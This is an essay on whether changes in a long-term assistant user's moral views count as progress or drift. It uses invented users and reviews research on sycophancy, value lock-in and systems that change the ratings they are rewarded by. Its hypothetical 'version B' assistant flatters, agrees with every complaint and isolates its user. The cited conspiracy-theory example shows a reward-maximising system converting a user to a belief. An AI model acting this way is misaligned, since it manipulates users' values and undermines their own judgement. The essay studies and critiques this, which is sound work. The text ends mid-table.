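# Telling moral progress from value drift in people who use an AI assistant for months

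## What it means for an assistant to change someone's values

Some people talk with an AI assistant nearly every day for months, about anything from tax forms to family quarrels, and many assistants now remember earlier conversations. A person's moral views may change over those months, partly because of what the assistant wrote. The change may be moral progress, which means an improvement in moral views or conduct. It may also be value drift, which here means a change in values that an assistant helped to cause and that no good reason supports. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters or what is right, as distinct from a passing want or a factual belief.

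### Dana and her father

Dana, a hypothetical user, talks most days for eight months with an assistant that remembers her. At the start she believes she owes her ageing father daily care, and she drives to his flat every evening after work. By the end she believes she owes him only a weekend visit, some phone calls and help finding a paid carer. Two different histories could lead to that belief.

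In version A the assistant mostly asked questions. When Dana complained about an evening, it asked what her father had said and what she thought he needed. It gave arguments for both carrying on and cutting back. She argued about both options with her brother and her friends for weeks and changed her mind more than once. In version B the assistant agreed with every complaint. It called her father toxic in the second month, and Dana started using the word too. By the fifth month she had stopped asking anyone else, since explaining it all again to a friend seemed like a lot of work.

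Ruben, also invented, changes in the opposite direction from Dana. He begins by believing he owes his ageing mother a call on Sundays, and after eight months he believes he owes her daily care. His story has the same two versions. In version B, the assistant praised every sacrifice and called his sister selfish for doing less, and he stopped talking to her about their mother's care. The assistant behaved the same way in Dana's version B, so a reader who is alarmed by Dana's but not by Ruben's is probably reacting to the beliefs they ended up with.

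*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, draws a similar contrast in real transcripts. It gives criteria for telling users who refined their values from users who took on positions foreign to them. Users who refine their values push back, feel clarity or relief, and speak of having decided. Signs that a user took on foreign positions include hedging, resentment, and a later sense of having been "talked into" a moral position. The criteria also require the user to connect the regret to the AI. This requirement makes the count conservative, but it would miss a Dana who is content in version B, since she too might feel relief and would certainly say that she had decided.

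### Facts, applications and values

When Dana says her values have changed, she could be describing a change in her factual beliefs, in how she applies a value she already held, or in the value itself.

Suppose Dana had thought her father could not cook or manage his tablets, and his doctor tells her he does both well. She still believes a daughter should give her father the care he needs, but she now thinks he needs less. Version B can also change what she believes about the facts, with worse results. The assistant has heard only Dana's side, and "toxic" is partly a claim about how her father behaves. If that claim is false, Dana may reach a bad conclusion even though her values haven't changed.

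Or suppose Dana has always believed in sharing burdens fairly at work and among friends, but never thought of her family in those terms. Then she notices that her brother lives nearer and visits once a month. Her standard of fairness hasn't changed, but she now sees that it applies to her family too. People can get better at noticing such cases, but they can also get worse if eight months of recounting slights have made the slights vivid and kindnesses hard to recall.

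The value itself changes if Dana stops thinking that being someone's child creates any special duty, and comes to believe that she owes her father what she would owe a pleasant neighbour. A rough way to tell this change from the others is to ask what would reverse it. After a bad report from the doctor, the first Dana would go back to the flat every evening. The Dana who no longer recognises a daughter's duty might go too, but out of pity, and she would think a kind neighbour had as much reason to go.

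In *1. Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, Ammann (2023) distinguishes three ways a value itself can change: replacement, development and refinement. Someone who gives up meat after changing their mind about the moral standing of animals has replaced a value. Someone who adds compassion to a long-held value of courage has developed a new one. Someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things, and comes to think it also rules out misleading people by other means, has refined a value. Dana could go through any of these. Her sense of duty might disappear, or it might remain but compete with a new regard for her own rest. She might also come to understand "caring for him" as seeing that he is well looked after, whoever does the cooking. This last change is hard to distinguish from a new application of an old value, and Dana may be unable to say which took place.

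Ammann adds that a genuine change of value must have been able to go another way. The person who refined their idea of honesty could instead have formed a view about white lies, or about whether reluctant honesty counts for less. When a value can reasonably develop in several directions, an assistant that someone uses most evenings is well placed to determine which one it takes, without ever arguing for a conclusion.

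One objection is that fundamental values never change and only shallow ones do. Ammann gives the example of a person who values a yellow box because it holds chocolates and loses interest once it is empty. On this view, Dana always wanted everyone in her family to do reasonably well, and has only learnt that nightly visits are a poor way to achieve that. Ammann replies that one can invent a deeper value behind any change, so the theory explains too much. The deeper value also tends to be so abstract ("pleasure", "utility") that it can't be used to predict what the person will do next. This reply succeeds against the claim that fundamental values cannot change, but it helps less in a particular case like Dana's, because she may have found a better means to something she wanted all along.

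Values also differ from wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common practice of treating a person's preferences as a full account of their values. It argues that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that it becomes unclear what aligning an AI with someone means once their preferences change. A woman who says "I don't want to drive over tonight" may no longer believe in the duty, or she may still believe in it and be tired. An assistant that tracks only what she says she wants will treat both cases alike.

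Even a questionnaire about values can pick up a temporary change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which a conversation of at most ten minutes moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control group that saw non-interactive AI material. The paper interprets this as a temporary change in which values were prominent, because a person's overall ranking of values generally changes slowly. If Dana filled in a questionnaire straight after a session, her answers might reflect the session. Asking her before the session and again some weeks later would give better evidence of her values.

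### Accounts of moral progress

Most writing on moral progress is about slavery, the position of women or the treatment of animals, and some of it is hard to apply to one person like Dana. In *Moral progress*, a survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) describe a broad conception that counts any morally desirable change, including a father's learning to be more patient with his children. Narrower conceptions exclude some desirable changes. Ruth Macklin, whom they quote, applied the term only to things such as events, institutions and practices in societies or periods of history. On Macklin's view, Dana cannot make moral progress, but she can presumably still become a better or worse person, so the same question about her remains in different terms. Schinkel and de Ruyter, in *Individual moral development and moral progress*, start instead from moral education's assumption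 that individuals can progress, whatever progress turns out to be.

Moral realists think that moral truths hold whatever anyone believes, so for them moral progress means bringing beliefs closer to those truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* calls this the discovery model. One of its examples is Peter Singer, who thinks unbiased reasoning leads to equal concern for everyone's interests. The model applies to individuals as well as societies. If there is a truth about what grown children owe their parents, Dana has moved towards it or away from it, and her new belief is either true in both versions A and B or false in both. According to the encyclopedia, though, Thomas Nagel holds that people could always have grasped some moral reasons by thinking, such as those against slavery, while others, such as those for freedom of religion, became available only after institutions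 and ideas had developed. Dana's belief that her own working life should be weighed against her father's wishes might depend on reasons of the second kind, and if so it would be odd to fault her grandmother for not having reached it.

*The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams, 1999) describes progress in belief as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, and progress in practices as putting that understanding into behaviour or institutions. This account fits the Dana who comes to see that care need not mean doing everything herself better than it fits the Dana who discards the duty, unless the second Dana does so because she better understands something else, such as fairness. *The dynamics of moral progress* (Hermann, 2019) objects that Moody-Adams's account is too individualistic and too intellectual, because changes in belief and in social practice are bound up with each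 other. Dana's case partly supports this objection, because whether she can think of a paid carer as a decent arrangement depends a good deal on whether decent paid carers exist where she lives.

*A method for moral progress* (Kitcher, 2022) defines progress as overcoming the problems of the present situation, "progress from rather than progress to", with no need for a final goal. The examples are social, but Kitcher means the method to guide individual moral practice as well. Kitcher looks for two sorts of problem. In exclusion, others ignore the complaints of people who are being wronged. In false consciousness, the wronged do not complain because they have absorbed the judgements of those around them. Dana's case could involve either. If she took on nightly care because people expect it of daughters and not of sons, her old belief looks like false consciousness and losing it looks like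 progress. But her father has complaints too, and in version B nobody hears them. Kitcher's test for a solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is whether everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation, with full information and mutual sympathy. Version A comes closer to that than version B, but the father is missing from the conversation in both.

Another familiar account equates progress with wider moral concern, as when people come to give moral weight to strangers, other races or animals. Singer made this the measure of progress. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), give it an important place but treat it as part of a provisional list of ten types, which also includes better moral concepts, better motivation and better compliance with valid norms. They study the progress of societies and consider individuals mainly as contributors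 to it. Applied to individuals, the wider-concern account oddly implies that Ruben progresses and Dana declines, regardless of how their values changed, because his concern has grown and hers has arguably shrunk. *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, an essay arguing for a pluralist account, lists forms of progress that fit Dana better, including reprioritising values and demoralisation, which happens when people stop treating something as a moral matter. Sauer and colleagues give lending money at interest as an example, but they specify *proper* demoralisation, so the main question is whether Dana's was proper.

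Buchanan and Powell also require that progress in the fullest sense involve people's moral capacities, such as their reasoning and moral motivation, and this requirement does carry over to individuals. They discuss the Roman emperor Caracalla, who in 212 extended citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire, perhaps only to raise taxes and recruit soldiers. That was an improvement, but if he did it for such reasons, it was not moral progress in the full sense. Dana in version B might be in a similar position. Her new belief could be the better one even if she reached it with very little moral thinking of her own.

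### Why months differ from one conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that brief exchanges with a chatbot can shift moral judgements for at least two weeks. Eight months of daily use involves several things that a short experiment leaves out.

An assistant's memory of a user can change what it writes. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and tested models with and without that context for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement tended to rise with context, and it rose most with a stored profile of the user, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models and types of context, and the study measured only the models' answers, not their effect on the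 people who read them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) followed with a controlled experiment on invented user profiles, to separate the effect of a matching profile from that of a conversation history full of personal and social detail. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, is closer to Dana's case. It includes "value-level sycophancy", which it tests with exaggerated statements of value that invite the model to agree. An example would be "A daughter owes nothing to a father who criticises her".

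A personalised assistant keeps adjusting its model of the user, but it can also change the user. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over time, cites earlier findings that personalised systems can shape the preferences and values they are supposed to adapt to. The opposite danger gets less attention. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant which anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. The paper points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to their future ones. Its proposed remedy, updating the model of the user quickly, would only partly prevent this. An assistant that classified Dana as a devoted daughter in the first week, then spent eight months helping her plan the evening visits, would also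 have influenced her values, even though no change would have been visible.

Users' trust in an assistant also builds up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an assistant's personality settings can lead users to see it as a friend rather than a tool. The paper notes that developers usually train models on preferences collected in single interactions, where a relationship-seeking manner is most appealing. Such training would favour the assistant in version B, whose every reply is pleasant to receive. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes a possible consequence, in which a person who consistently consults the AI instead of reflecting for themselves gradually loses trust in their intuition and the sense of being the author of their life. Users who stay in control of the central ideas seem better able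 to keep that sense of ownership, although the evidence is more about things people make with AI than about what they believe.

Finally, the steps can be very small. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a catalogue of the effects of sustained use, includes a drift in users' values and goals, which it says can be observed only over long periods. Another mechanism it describes is small shifts that compound over many sessions. In October Dana skipped a Tuesday visit to her father, and the assistant said that this was healthy. By March a weekly visit felt generous. She never deliberately decided that she owed him less, and there was no single large claim that she, or anyone who knew her, could have examined and rejected.

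### Four ways of judging the change

Someone who wants to know whether Dana has grown or drifted can go about it in four ways.

- The first is to judge the new values themselves, and ask whether what she now believes about her father is morally better than what she believed before.
- The no-AI baseline compares her with the Dana who never used the assistant, and asks how her values would have developed then.
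- Endorsement on reflection leaves the verdict to Dana, and asks whether she approves of the change after informed and unhurried thought, including thought about how she wants her values to be open to change (her meta-preferences).
- A process criterion looks at how the change came about, for instance whether it came through reasons she could examine and reject or through manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

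By the process criterion, a change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever its content. Ammann has worked out one account of what makes a change legitimate. The criteria can easily conflict. Suppose that in version B Dana's father ends up better off with a carer he likes, that her brother had been about to talk her into cutting back anyway, and that a year later, having reread the whole history, she is still glad. Her values may well be better, she would probably have reached them without the assistant, and she endorses them. The only remaining objection is to the process, because the assistant agreed with everything she said for eight months.

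## Judging the change by whether the new values are better

The most direct way to judge Dana's change is to ask whether she is right about what she owes her father. Moral progress means improvement, so we can't detect it without considering what she now believes. Suppose two men also talk with an assistant for months. One reads arguments on both sides about the refugees in his town, discusses them with friends, changes his mind more than once, and concludes that the local hospital should turn refugees away. The other drops a lifelong contempt for gay people because his assistant keeps calling him big-hearted and he has come to like the description. Under a process criterion, the first change would pass and the second would fail, even though only the second man's values have improved.

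People who prefer another test usually still rely at some point on whether the new values are better. Careful reasoning appeals to people partly because it tends to lead to better views, and a method of discussion that reliably made people crueller would soon lose its supporters. The man who would close the hospital to refugees may endorse his new view after long thought, and he might have reached it without any AI, but the view is no less cruel for either reason.

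### AI moral advisers

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe software that would take a person's own moral criteria and work out which option satisfies them best. It could help a shopper who cares about animals but has no time to find out which eggs are really free-range. The software is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the software starts from the user's values. It can infer them by asking about particular cases, since few people could name their moral theory. A panel of moral experts would set some basic filters, such as a refusal to advise on killing or stealing. Within those limits, users could choose different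 versions, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.

Such an adviser would judge Dana's conduct mostly by her own values. But Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism and regard this as a first step. They hope the software will later suggest other values, report what moral leaders chose in similar situations, and act as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), a comparison of personas for AI moral assistants, argues more openly that these assistants should aim at "elevation", which means revealing users' blind spots and promoting higher moral reasoning. It recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" persona as the default, with a questioning, Socratic persona taking over only when users ask to explore their values. Under that design, the assistant would mostly set Dana an example of good conduct and would seldom question her about her own standards unless she asked.

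Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that even the adviser built on the user's own values leaves the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the result, and if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. In their alternative, the user answers first and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant checks her facts, points out vague concepts and bad logic, and warns her if she is short of sleep or hungry. Lara later expanded this design, under the name SocrAI, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai raise a related worry in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, arguing that advice improves people's motives by inspiring them to act morally, not by merely telling them how to act.

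The assistant in Dana's version A behaves rather like the Socratic one. The Socratic assistant still needs some standard for judging the content of users' conclusions, though a more limited one. Lara and Deckers want it to alert users whose conclusions depart a long way from common sense or the law, so someone has to decide which departures deserve a warning. They would also have ethicists help define concepts such as guilt and personhood.

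### Where the standard comes from

A language model's moral standard comes from its training. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on models as advisers, says they take on the priorities and biases of their training data and of the procedures developers use to align them. It cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas, although each model was consistent with itself. Dana might therefore get a different verdict by switching providers, and the two could sound equally confident.

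Users also generally don't know what the standard is. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, points out that AI moral advisers rarely state their ethical assumptions, and cites evidence that more recent ChatGPT models lean towards utilitarian answers, a tendency that users and developers may not notice. Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, suggest how users might experience this. One participant had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI described the situation as ambiguous and suggested that saving five people could be right.

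A standard that came from training could still be correct, just as Dana's isn't false because she got it from her parents and perhaps a church. The more serious problem is that the assistant may apply its standard inconsistently. *Recognition Without Authorization* also reports results from ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, in which models tended to protect users' self-image and affirm both sides of moral conflicts. Dana's assistant might tell her that she is right to cut back and tell her brother that he is right to expect more of her. Its agreement would then give no evidence about whose view is better.

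Lara and Deckers go further and doubt that a machine could judge moral content at all. They imagine a man who has found sea creatures that look like mussels and is about to cook them when one speaks to him. They argue that a computer would miss the moral importance of this because it can only use features that someone specified in advance. This part of their argument is dated, since a current language model would certainly comment on an animal that talks. Their point about fixed standards holds up better. A machine built on nineteenth-century values would have included that century's views on slavery and women, and one built on today's values presumably includes mistakes that we don't yet recognise.

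### When the yardstick changes with the person

When Dana's values change, the standard she would use to judge the change also changes. In the first week she would have called a weekly visit neglect, but by the eighth month she may call her earlier nightly visits a guilty habit that did neither of them much good. Both times she would be correctly applying the values she held then, and she would conclude that the other set was worse.

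Giubilini and Savulescu discuss this difficulty as the "bootstrapping problem", which critics have raised against using drugs to improve people's morals. If a drug makes someone too empathetic, she will judge the result with the moral capacities the drug altered, and may be pleased with it. They reply that education has the same problem, since pupils also judge their schooling by standards they partly learnt there. They add that people can examine an outside adviser more easily than their own dispositions, but admit that this is not enough, because the adviser applies the user's own criteria.

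An assistant that remembers Dana must also choose which of her values to judge by. If it keeps those of the first week, it will count nearly any loosening of her duties as decline, even when the loosening is growth. If it updates them, each small step will look acceptable by the values she held just before it, and version B will pass at every step. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a paper on personalised moral assistants, makes a related criticism of advisers that work from a given set of values, since people's values often change and often aren't held explicitly. The assistant could use its own standard instead, but that raises every question about its training again.

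Giubilini and Savulescu offer a partial way out. They expect the adviser to sometimes give answers that the user finds hard to accept. A person who has entered utilitarian principles may hear that she should give most of her income to charity. She can then give more than she used to, adopt a milder principle, or decide that she is not a utilitarian. She is looking for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a balance between general principles and judgements about cases. Dana can look for it by using the values that have stayed the same to examine those that have changed. Suppose she has always believed that it is wrong to let down someone who is counting on you. If her father is counting on the evening visits, both the earlier and the later Dana have a reason to doubt the new arrangement. The method gets weaker as more of her values change, and after a long enough drift she may have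 few unchanged values left to use. One could also ask what she would approve of under ideal reflection, which is a form of the endorsement standard.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

Sometimes the two Danas would agree about what has gone wrong. Lara and Deckers observe that facts can't fully verify a moral judgement but can refute one that depends on a false premise. Suppose Dana thinks she owes her father less because he is punishing her by ignoring her calls, but in fact he can't hear the phone. Neither Dana should want that false belief to decide what she owes him.

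Contradictions that the person accepts as contradictions are also a fairly reliable basis for judging the change. Ruben now calls his sister selfish for giving their mother less than daily care. Eight months ago he只 called their mother once a week, on Sundays, and he doesn't think he was selfish then. If he admits that the two judgements conflict, he has to give one up, but consistency alone doesn't tell him whether to forgive his sister or condemn his earlier self. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask in such cases for an ultimate criterion that makes all the person's judgements coherent. That asks too much, since many thoughtful people weigh loyalty, fairness and happiness case by case and deny that any single principle ranks them.

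Some conclusions are also so bad that it hardly matters which moral theory is right. If Dana began taking money from her father's account as payment for her evenings, an assistant could object without first deciding what children owe their parents. Giubilini and Savulescu's filters cover such cases.

Dana's actual question is harder to settle. *Deflecting the Value Compass* uses three real dilemmas in which a defensible recommendation existed on either side, and one resembles hers. A 23-year-old man who provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away while his family's finances were getting worse. The researchers told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think without recommending anything, and all three moved people's reported priorities in much the same directions, mainly by raising values such as achievement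 and power. Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. It might help a carer who has never put himself first, but it wouldn't help a brother who already visits once a month. An assistant can correct Dana's facts without taking sides, but if it acts on its own view of how a daughter should treat her father, it takes a side on a question that reasonable people disagree about.

### One standard for a billion people

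An assistant with firm views on filial duty might influence a billion people, rather than the few relatives an aunt with the same views would, so its mistakes could do much more harm. Lara and Deckers argue that moral progress needs pluralism and therefore dissent. They draw on John Stuart Mill's point that nobody can challenge an established morality if there are no other proposals. Abolitionists began as a minority. If everyone in their day had taken moral advice from a machine that reflected prevailing opinion, there might have been fewer abolitionists and fewer people willing to hear them out.

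Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give this worry a mathematical form. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations of it and also consults the AI, and the AI learns from what people believe. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the inflated confidence and passes it on. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that people give to the AI's. If

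(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1,

the echoed confidence grows exponentially while real observations accumulate only at a steady rate. Early errors swamp later evidence, and the group settles with certainty on a wrong answer. With 100 people and one AI, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

The model assumes that people never talk to one another and never trust the AI less for having learnt from them. Qiu and colleagues note that people may also trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking counteracts lock-in. How much people trust an AI on moral questions is uncertain. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reviews evidence that people resist algorithmic judgement because they think an algorithm has no mind, but Richter cites a finding that people rated AI as more trustworthy than human ethics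 experts. The model also assumes that there is a true value, which the group can miss. If there is no single right answer about how often Dana should visit, the same feedback could still make everyone agree, but it would be odd to call that locking in an error.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their opinions. On four contested topics, including whether population decline is a good thing, the agents converged near one extreme. People might not behave like this. The benchmark *DEBATE* (2025) compares AI agents with human discussion groups. In twenty groups that human annotators labelled, disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among agents running on a Llama model. The choice of model matters too. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*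 (2026), agents with firmly opposed personas stayed in two camps when they ran on GPT-4.1 but largely gave up their positions on Claude Opus 5.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, kept those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how far apart they lay in a large tree of related concepts. Over the year, the concepts became less diverse among GPT-4 users and more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. When the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downwards on all three occasions they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know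 why the drops occurred. They also measured the topics people raise rather than the opinions they hold, so two users who both ask about euthanasia make the data less diverse even if they disagree about it completely.

Experiments that measured people's views directly have not found them becoming more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the 150 participants who talked with a model moved in a common direction relative to the control group, but their value profiles and the advice they wrote did not detectably converge. With only 50 people for each model and 50 in the control group, however, an average shift was easier to detect than a change in spread. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest, as a control group, about travel. Opinions on the policies became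 slightly more spread out after the conversations, but the increase in standard deviation, about 0.1, was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Each person had only one conversation, lasting about ten minutes on average, and policy opinions are only partly moral.

The six models influenced people in strikingly similar ways, so having several providers may protect diversity less than the models' disagreement on everyday dilemmas suggests. Using different languages may not protect it much either. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with international surveys. The model's answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. The study measured what the model writes, and nobody yet knows how far its readers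 will follow it over years of use.

### A moral AI that leaves fewer moral people

An assistant's good standard might spread and still do harm. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who send AI agents to deal with strangers. Each side can cooperate or defect. In the paper's numerical example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also place an extra value of 3 on mutual cooperation for its own sake, so they cooperate if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. Everyone can choose an unconstrained AI or a "moral" one that cannot defect, and each side can see which the other has chosen.

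Suppose that 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, cooperation requires half, so everyone defects and earns 1. With the moral AI available, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70% of the cooperators adopt it. The other cooperators keep the unconstrained AI but cooperate with anyone who has visibly committed. Selfish people never adopt the moral AI and exploit those who do. Selfish people now earn about 2.1 on average and cooperators about 1.3, so everyone gains, but the selfish gain most. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common over time. The share of cooperators therefore falls towards one in six, where nobody wants the moral AI and everyone defects again. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts the moral AI and the decline stops, but other outcomes still favour the selfish.

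In this model, the AI affects which kinds of people become common, but nobody changes their mind, so the result can't show whether Dana or Ruben has drifted. The result also depends on an AI that binds its user's actions, which a chatbot that gives advice does not do. The model still gives a reason not to judge an assistant only by the conduct it produces now. If Ruben's assistant held him to daily care, his mother would be well looked after, and his sister could safely do even less.

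### Shared improvement is also uniformity

Defenders of the content standard have a good answer to the worry about uniformity, because growing agreement can be moral progress. The near-universal condemnation of slavery is among the clearest examples. If a billion people gave up the same cruel belief because of an assistant, a measure such as the one Qiu and colleagues applied to WildChat could record a loss of diversity, but one would have to judge the content of the change to know whether that loss was bad.

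The answer works best for clear cases, such as whether Dana's father can hear the phone, where people don't need a variety of opinions. It works less well where reasonable people disagree, because some views that nearly everyone now holds are probably wrong, and people will need dissenters to find out which. Agreement does much less damage if people can still reverse it. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. The public came to reject slavery without making the arguments for it impossible to hear.

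Fitting each assistant to its user would keep people different from one another, but Qiu and colleagues think this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and Dana's version B would be one of the small ones. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes instead that people talk with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of wisdom, so that they meet real disagreement. This would help only if the traditions differed in practice and if someone as tired as Dana kept talking to the interlocutors she found annoying. If most users came to share her new view of ageing parents, an opinion survey would not show whether they had improved or drifted together. A more useful check would be whether the assistant still makes the case for driving over every evening as well as someone who does it would, and whether anyone who hears that case ever changes their mind.

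## Judging the change against a life without the AI

Even if Dana's new view of her duty is worse than her old one, the assistant may not have caused the change. People often revise their ideas about ageing parents, for example after a bad winter, a promotion or a frank talk with a brother. If the assistant changed Dana's view, she would have thought differently without it. The no-AI baseline is therefore the view Dana would hold now if she had never used the assistant.

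This comparison helps avoid two mistakes that people can make when they compare someone's values only before and after using the assistant. The first is to attribute a change to the assistant that would have happened anyway. Suppose Dana would have cut back on her visits by spring because her new job ends late. Then the assistant didn't cause the change in her values over the eight months. The second is to miss the assistant's influence because her values look the same before and after, when she would have become less devoted if it hadn't planned her visits.

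The baseline also seems to avoid an argument about ethics, because people only have to decide what would have happened without the AI, not what daughters owe their fathers. An assistant that leaves people on the path they were already on seems to respect all of them, whatever they believe.

### A person whose ratings change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the comparison a mathematical form. They start from the standard reinforcement learning model, in which a system takes actions that change the state of the world and receives a reward at each step from a fixed reward function. In their version, the reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ also depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state". This includes everything about the person that affects how they would rate what the system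 does, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Dana may rate the same reply differently in October and in May, possibly in part because the reply itself changed her.

A policy, π, is a rule for what the system does in each situation. The framework assumes that there is an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system always does nothing. θ still moves under this policy, because people change without any help. Carroll and colleagues call the probabilities of the different paths it might take the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it alters those probabilities:

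P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | π₀).

The definition compares whole paths, so an assistant has influenced Dana if it brought her in March to a view she would otherwise have reached in June. It also covers both good and bad influence, whether deliberate or a side effect. A system rewarded only for behaving at random would still count as influencing people if its random actions changed them.

Because θ is so broad, it also changes when Dana merely learns a new fact about her father. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief generally should not count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that current methods of learning from human feedback can fully separate the two. Anyone who uses the framework to look for value drift has to separate them first.

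### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him one, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and inaction at +10. As a believer, he rates them at +100 and −100, respectively.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, an objective called real-time reward. Exposure earns −100 from the natural Bob at the first step and +100 from the converted Bob at every later step, while inaction earns 10 per step. A system that plans one step ahead therefore leaves Bob alone (−100 against 10), as does one that plans two steps ahead (0 against 20). Over three steps, exposure totals 100 and inaction 30, so the system converts him. It also converts him over any longer horizon,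 because each further step adds 100 to the total for exposure and only 10 to the total for inaction.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who have two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

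A defender of real-time reward could add up the ratings and argue that Bob is better off converted, but only by assuming that the two Bobs use the same scale. Both have a reason to exaggerate, and nothing in the model would stop them. The natural Bob could rate exposure at −1,000 to protect himself, and the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in reply.

The sum can also favor influence that both versions of the person oppose. In another of the paper's examples, the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it, so both versions prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction scores 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed person rates everything higher. An assistant could score well in the same way just by putting Dana in a generous mood.

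### Holding people to their first values

A natural fix is to judge everything by Bob's initial values, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when he first uses the system, it will show him conspiracy theories at every step. Suppose a friend then talks him out of it. He now rates exposure at −100, but the system still scores it at +100, as he would have at the start, so it shows him another theory and he becomes a believer again.

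Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that a system artificially keeps one person in the same state of mind. The lock-in that Qiu and colleagues modelled affects a whole group. Asking Bob for his views again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same. Likewise, an assistant that kept to Ruben's first-week values would hold him to his Sunday phone call, whatever he later learnt about his mother.

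An assistant that judges only by a person's initial values may still change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and rate each step at −10. An assistant that counts only his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

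Choosing between a person's earlier and later selves seems unavoidable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this choice for systems that learn people's moral preferences. Such a system could follow a person's latest preferences, earlier ones or a combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each is listed here with what a system pursuing it would do to Bob, if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and to Derek.

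| Objective | What the system aims for | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings from the person as he is at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | High ratings of the whole history from the person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | High ratings by the values he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
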